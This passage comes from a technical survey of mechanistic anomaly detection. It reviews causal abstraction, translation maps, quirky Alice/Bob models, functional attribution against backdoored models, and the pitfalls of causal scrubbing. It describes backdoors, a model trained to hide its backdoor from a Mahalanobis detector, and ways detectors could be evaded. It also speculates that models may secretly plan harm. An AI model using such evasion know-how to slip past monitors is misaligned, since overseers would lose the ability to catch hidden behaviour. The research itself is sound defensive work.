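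An abstraction that discards too little or too much can miss anomalies. In the toy case, "output equals A" and "output equals A or B" fit the trusted inputs equally well, and a preference for the smaller rule selects "output equals A", the only one of the two that can detect an anomaly. *MAD Agenda* proposes enforcing this preference with a complexity penalty, so that an explanation of one mechanism doesn't also cover others. But the same preference favours a map that ignores B's activation over one that uses it, so the detector misses the case where both facts are true. And if H is too small to predict the network even on trusted inputs, those inputs will have high and varied scores, and a real anomaly may not stand out.

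The notes leave open how to balance simplicity against accuracy. If a model is secretly planning something harmful, "it acts normally" is a simpler but less accurate explanation of its behaviour than "it acts normally but sometimes does something strange". Jenner considered defining the best abstraction as the smallest one that is exactly consistent and retains a chosen piece of information about the output. He later added that a unique smallest such abstraction always exists, but did not consider this important progress. However, he expected that in practice the definition would often select the full computation, so requiring exact consistency does not settle the matter.

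### How powerful should the translation maps be?

Even a small H that predicts the output can be uninformative if τ is powerful enough. For example, suppose an early layer of the network still contains all the information in the input. A powerful τ could compute the final answer from that layer, and H would only need to copy the answer from node to node. H would be small, consistent and accurate, but τ would contain the algorithm, so the match would reveal little about how the network reaches its answer.

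Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind for the Stanford approach to causal abstraction. In their setting, a reversible map rewrites the activations of each layer as a new set of variables, and groups of these variables correspond to the nodes of H. Interventions use only values that arise from real inputs, as in interchange interventions. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

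- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so that it and the algorithm give the same outputs.

"Any algorithm" thus means any algorithm for the task the network performs. The paper describes the assumptions as reasonable but notes that the second and third can fail. It also describes the map in its proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since the map requires perfect information about the network and its activations. The proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from data.

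To address this, they trained maps of different complexity and measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out data. One task was the shape comparison described earlier, with vectors in place of shapes. Linear maps found the expected algorithm in the early layers of a trained three-layer network but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps were close to perfect in all three. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex nonlinear maps still reached over 80% accuracy.

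In their language-model experiments, Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and chooses the answer accordingly. With nonlinear maps, it matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy. These models cannot do the task, so the results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

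Accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map for the comparison-task algorithm that copies the first vector to an intermediate node. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, because the activations did seem to contain the vector.

These results show that a trained map can supply structure that the network lacks. They do not carry over directly to the local test, which uses maps of a different form and also compares intermediate values, but a detector that learns τ faces the same risk. In a further experiment on the sentences, the learned map failed when none of the names in the test data had appeared in training. A detector that relied on such a map could wrongly report an anomalous mechanism when a sentence contained unfamiliar names.

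Restricting τ to linear maps reduces the danger, because a linear map can do little computation of its own. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, even before the first step. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Linear maps also take little compute to train, which helps with large models.

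Restricting τ to linear maps assumes that the network encodes the relevant concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear τ may be unable to capture these. If H needs such a concept, it will fit the trusted inputs badly, and if only an anomalous mechanism uses one, the detector may miss the anomaly. The accuracy of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and recommend deciding case by case, with linear maps where there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear. For anomaly detection, that is hard to judge in advance because the features that matter most may be ones that the trusted inputs never activate.

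## What do experiments show, and what could mislead such a detector?

No one appears to have published a test of an abstraction-based detector on a large model. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that work aimed specifically at MAD has been rare. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some researchers have tested other kinds of detector on tasks built for MAD, and others have used abstractions to judge individual inputs, but for different purposes.

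### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, trained "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it names Bob. On addition, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector is trained only on Alice's answers and then has to flag Bob's, including those that match Alice's.

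EleutherAI reported that a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on the first version of the task, from 2023. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. But a detector could do well on that version just by flagging every prompt whose name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted inputs contain four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test inputs contain twelve other names of each type and the hardest quarter. Normal test inputs also differ from the trusted ones, so a detector that flags everything unfamiliar will do badly.

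The simplest detectors measure how unusual the activations are, either by Mahalanobis distance or by the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. Attribution-based detectors instead use the estimated effects of interventions. For each attention head (a component that moves information between words), they estimate how much replacing the head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The reasoning is that, where Alice and Bob disagree, some change inside the model should switch its answer from Bob's to Alice's. A variant called probe shift estimates how much such interventions would reduce the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the model's output.

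These methods are closer to causal abstraction than activation distances are, because they depend on what the activations do. They still involve no simpler model H and no translation map. Johnston and colleagues tested them on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and obtained these average AUROCs:

| Information used | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
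| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |

With the same scoring rule, attribution scored at most about 0.01 higher than activations on Mistral and 0.03 to 0.10 lower on Llama. Even the small lead on Mistral is doubtful, because an earlier EleutherAI blog post reports 0.871 for activations with the Mahalanobis distance on that model, higher than any attribution or probe-shift result in the post.

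Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detectors reached 1.000 on both models, so no method could score higher on these datasets. Attribution did much better than activations on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With the local outlier factor on Mistral, activations scored 0.513 and attribution scored 0.957. The two kinds of information therefore seem to be partly independent, but simply combining them did not improve the results.

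Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on some datasets, so low scores there are weak evidence against the detectors. It did learn this for questions about city populations and for sentiment, yet the detectors averaged only 0.49 and 0.53 on these. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test inputs did better overall, averaging up to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Using test inputs suits someone who can collect odd behaviour and review it later, but not someone who has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs.

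On Mistral, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. This fits the aim of MAD well, because the detector must be responding to something other than the output. It is less clear whether it is responding to the mechanism. Detectors did well mainly where Alice's and Bob's prompts were linearly separable in the activations, and that separation could reflect the type of name or the way the model reaches its answer.

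Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, though they may be useful when the stakes are low. Jenner later wrote that he had stayed too attached to an idea that did not beat simple baselines. It is unclear whether he meant abstractions, so his remark cannot count as a negative result for them.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues define a shared mechanism differently. In their definition, two outputs share a mechanism to the extent that small changes in the network's weights affect them in the same way. The idea comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how a training example affects a model's behaviour.

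Their detector takes 1,000 to 2,000 small random steps through weights close to the trained ones. At each step it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input x. The loss is measured against the network's own original output, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The score is the average correlation between the recorded losses:

s(x) = mean over trusted inputs z of Corr_w( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w) )

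Here w stands for the altered weights and ℓ for the loss. A low score means that the new output and the trusted ones don't depend on the weights in a common way. The authors expect backdoors to produce low scores because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal outputs. They confirmed this geometric picture only in a toy model trained on shrunken images of digits.

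On backdoored image classifiers, they report the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images) / 2

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the researchers' best method for scoring inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. They set each run-time detector's threshold to the value that gave it the highest rating, which a developer could not do without labelled anomalies.

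The language-model results are stronger. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to reply with a fixed hostile sentence whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based baseline. In another test, they trained the model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. Functional attribution scored 1.000 and the best baseline 0.910. This does not show that functional attribution would withstand training designed to evade it. A model could perhaps also learn to keep an abstraction's consistency error low, since that error, like the Mahalanobis distance, is computed from activations.

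The authors also report a perfect score on quirky addition. But their version of the task had only Alice and Bob as characters and no shift from easy to hard questions. Simple activation detectors had already scored 1.000 on the harder version.

The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in either study. The activation baselines took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The authors suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to check the inputs it flags. Even so, the results make functional attribution a serious competitor to abstractions, because it requires no choice of nodes, no H and no translation map.

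### Accounts that hold on only some inputs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to an abstraction-based detector. It tests ways to predict whether a language model's answer is correct on inputs that differ from those researchers have checked. The best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an abstraction H of how the model solves the task on the checked inputs. In the simplest case, H has one node V between input and output, and an alignment method finds the part of the activations that corresponds to V.

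The method then runs the model on the new input and copies the value of that part into runs on several verified inputs. If the model's answer to the new input depends on V in the way H describes, the copied value should be enough to reproduce that answer. The score measures how strongly the model favours that answer in these runs.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks. One task is to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and its unfamiliar inputs give prices in lira instead of dollars. On unfamiliar inputs, the method's average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, including the model's confidence and probes that ignore causal roles.

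This is evidence that checking a known abstraction on each new input can be useful, but it is not evidence about anomalies, because a model may reach a right answer by a new mechanism or a wrong answer by its usual one. The approach also needs inputs with known correct answers, and H came from earlier research instead of being learned.

If the method were used for MAD on the network that computes "A or B", with V corresponding to A, it would give the same results as the rule "output equals A". It would flag an input on which only B is true, because copying "A is false" into a trusted run gives False instead of True. But it would miss an input on which both are true.

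Counterfactual simulation assumes that H describes the normal cases well. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, examine how far such an assumption holds within a task. They test pairs of inputs that a model answers correctly, and call a pair compatible if interchange interventions in both directions give the outputs that H predicts. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are compatible, and train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

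In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?". According to H, the model finds the answer through the position of the relevant statement. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of the input pairs were compatible. H held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could identify the inputs on which H holds, and 98% of interventions among the inputs it selected gave the predicted result.

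A detector built on this H would find mismatches for most positions in the list even when the model is behaving normally. Raising the threshold would stop the false alarms but could hide real anomalies. Using the classifier to exclude the middle positions would leave those positions unchecked. It is also not known where the classifier would place an anomalous input, since Li and colleagues trained and tested it on correctly answered inputs of the same kind.

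Another of their experiments reproduces the "A or B" problem in a trained network. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a true-or-false fact about the input. At one place in the network, the activations seemed to represent the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. In fact the activations were tracking o₃ alone, and the successes came mainly from inputs on which "o₁ and o₂" was false, where the answer is the same as o₃. They used the failures to find the missing part of H, and recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure. This was possible only because "o₁ and o₂" was true on some of their inputs and false on others. If it had been false on every trusted input, the incomplete account would have looked correct.

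If one H does not fit all normal inputs, another option is to use several. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) assigns different inputs to different abstractions. Any input that none of them explains goes to a trivial abstraction, which makes no claim about the steps between input and output. The paper defines the strength of the combined account as the share of inputs outside this trivial group.

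In one experiment, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions on 64 possible inputs. When every interchange intervention had to succeed, single abstractions covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of abstractions covered 75% and another 88%. When 80% success was enough, each single abstraction already covered every input, so combining them improves coverage only under a strict standard.

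Combining abstractions could reduce a detector's false alarms by allowing for several normal mechanisms. But it would leave the trivial group almost unchecked, and each added abstraction is another that an anomaly could match. Pîslar and colleagues did not test this. They also chose the groups using interventions on the inputs they wanted to explain, so their results do not show how well the assignment would work on new inputs.

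### Wrong accounts that pass causal scrubbing

A developer also has to avoid starting from a false H. H passes causal scrubbing if the replacements it permits leave the network's average performance unchanged. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests this method on small artificial graphs whose true workings are known. In the first test, a graph added four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses proposed a different order. Scrubbing worked as intended, with the loss rising as the proposed order moved further from the true one.

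Causal scrubbing accepted a false hypothesis when changes in error on different inputs cancelled out. Suppose the correct output is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, but the network L just returns the first bit. L is wrong on two of the four inputs, so its average error is 0.5. Suppose the false hypothesis H is that L returns the second bit. Scrubbing then keeps the second bit and randomises the first, which makes L right half the time on every input. The average error is still 0.5, so H passes.

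The same can happen when the network does better than chance. In another example, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last element is either 1 or −1. L gives the correct sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. A false H claims that L ignores the last element, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

- In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0.
- In a quarter of cases, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4.
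- In the remaining half, the element stays the same and the error is 2.

The average is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as before. Random labels would give an error of about 6, so H appears to explain all of the network's performance. Cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes, because otherwise no replacement could improve its output.

A false H can also pass because scrubbing uses information that the network does not have. Suppose each input contains a hidden bit. L can read the bit on easy inputs, which make up half of the total, but on hard inputs it has to guess and is right half the time. L is therefore right on ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of all inputs. Suppose also that, according to H, L always works out the bit. Scrubbing may then replace L's output on any input with its output on another input that has the same bit. Half of the replacements come from easy inputs and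 are always right, and half come from hard inputs and are right half the time, so overall accuracy is still ¾. Accuracy on hard inputs rises from ½ to ¾ because the choice of replacements depends on a bit that L could not read, and this offsets the fall from 1 to ¾ on easy inputs.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends comparing the loss on each input separately, which exposes all three false accounts. In the list example, the average error becomes 1 for lists that end in 1 and 3 for lists that end in −1, instead of 2 for both. But errors can also cancel within a single input. If the last element could be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, a list ending in 0 would have errors of 1, 2 and 3 after the three possible replacements, and the average would still be 2. To detect this, one would have to look at each replacement separately or judge H by its worst result, though the worst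 result gives less information about how wrong H is.

Redwood Research uses averages because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and a test that required H to reproduce every output would require it to account for the noise too. For example, a network may store two variables in one neuron, so that each sometimes disturbs the other. A reasonable H might include both variables and leave the disturbance as unexplained error. Scrubbing then moves the errors to different inputs, so a strict comparison for each input would reject this H, even though the average size of the errors stays about the same.

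The detector reconstructed from the local test is less exposed to these faults because it scores every input separately and adds up mismatches that are never negative, so a good match in one place cannot cancel a bad one elsewhere. The danger is greater if a developer chooses H by scrubbing and then relies on it. For example, if H leaves out the last element of the list, the detector might fail to detect that the network has started to use that element in a new way.

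Scoring each input separately does not help when H is true but too vague. If H has a single node for "sort the list", it fits a network that uses quicksort as well as one that uses mergesort. Scrubbing cannot distinguish the two because it treats functions with the same inputs and outputs as equivalent. A detector built on this H would also miss a switch from one algorithm to the other, which changes the mechanism but not the output. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Dividing the node into smaller steps fixes this but makes H larger and harder to find.
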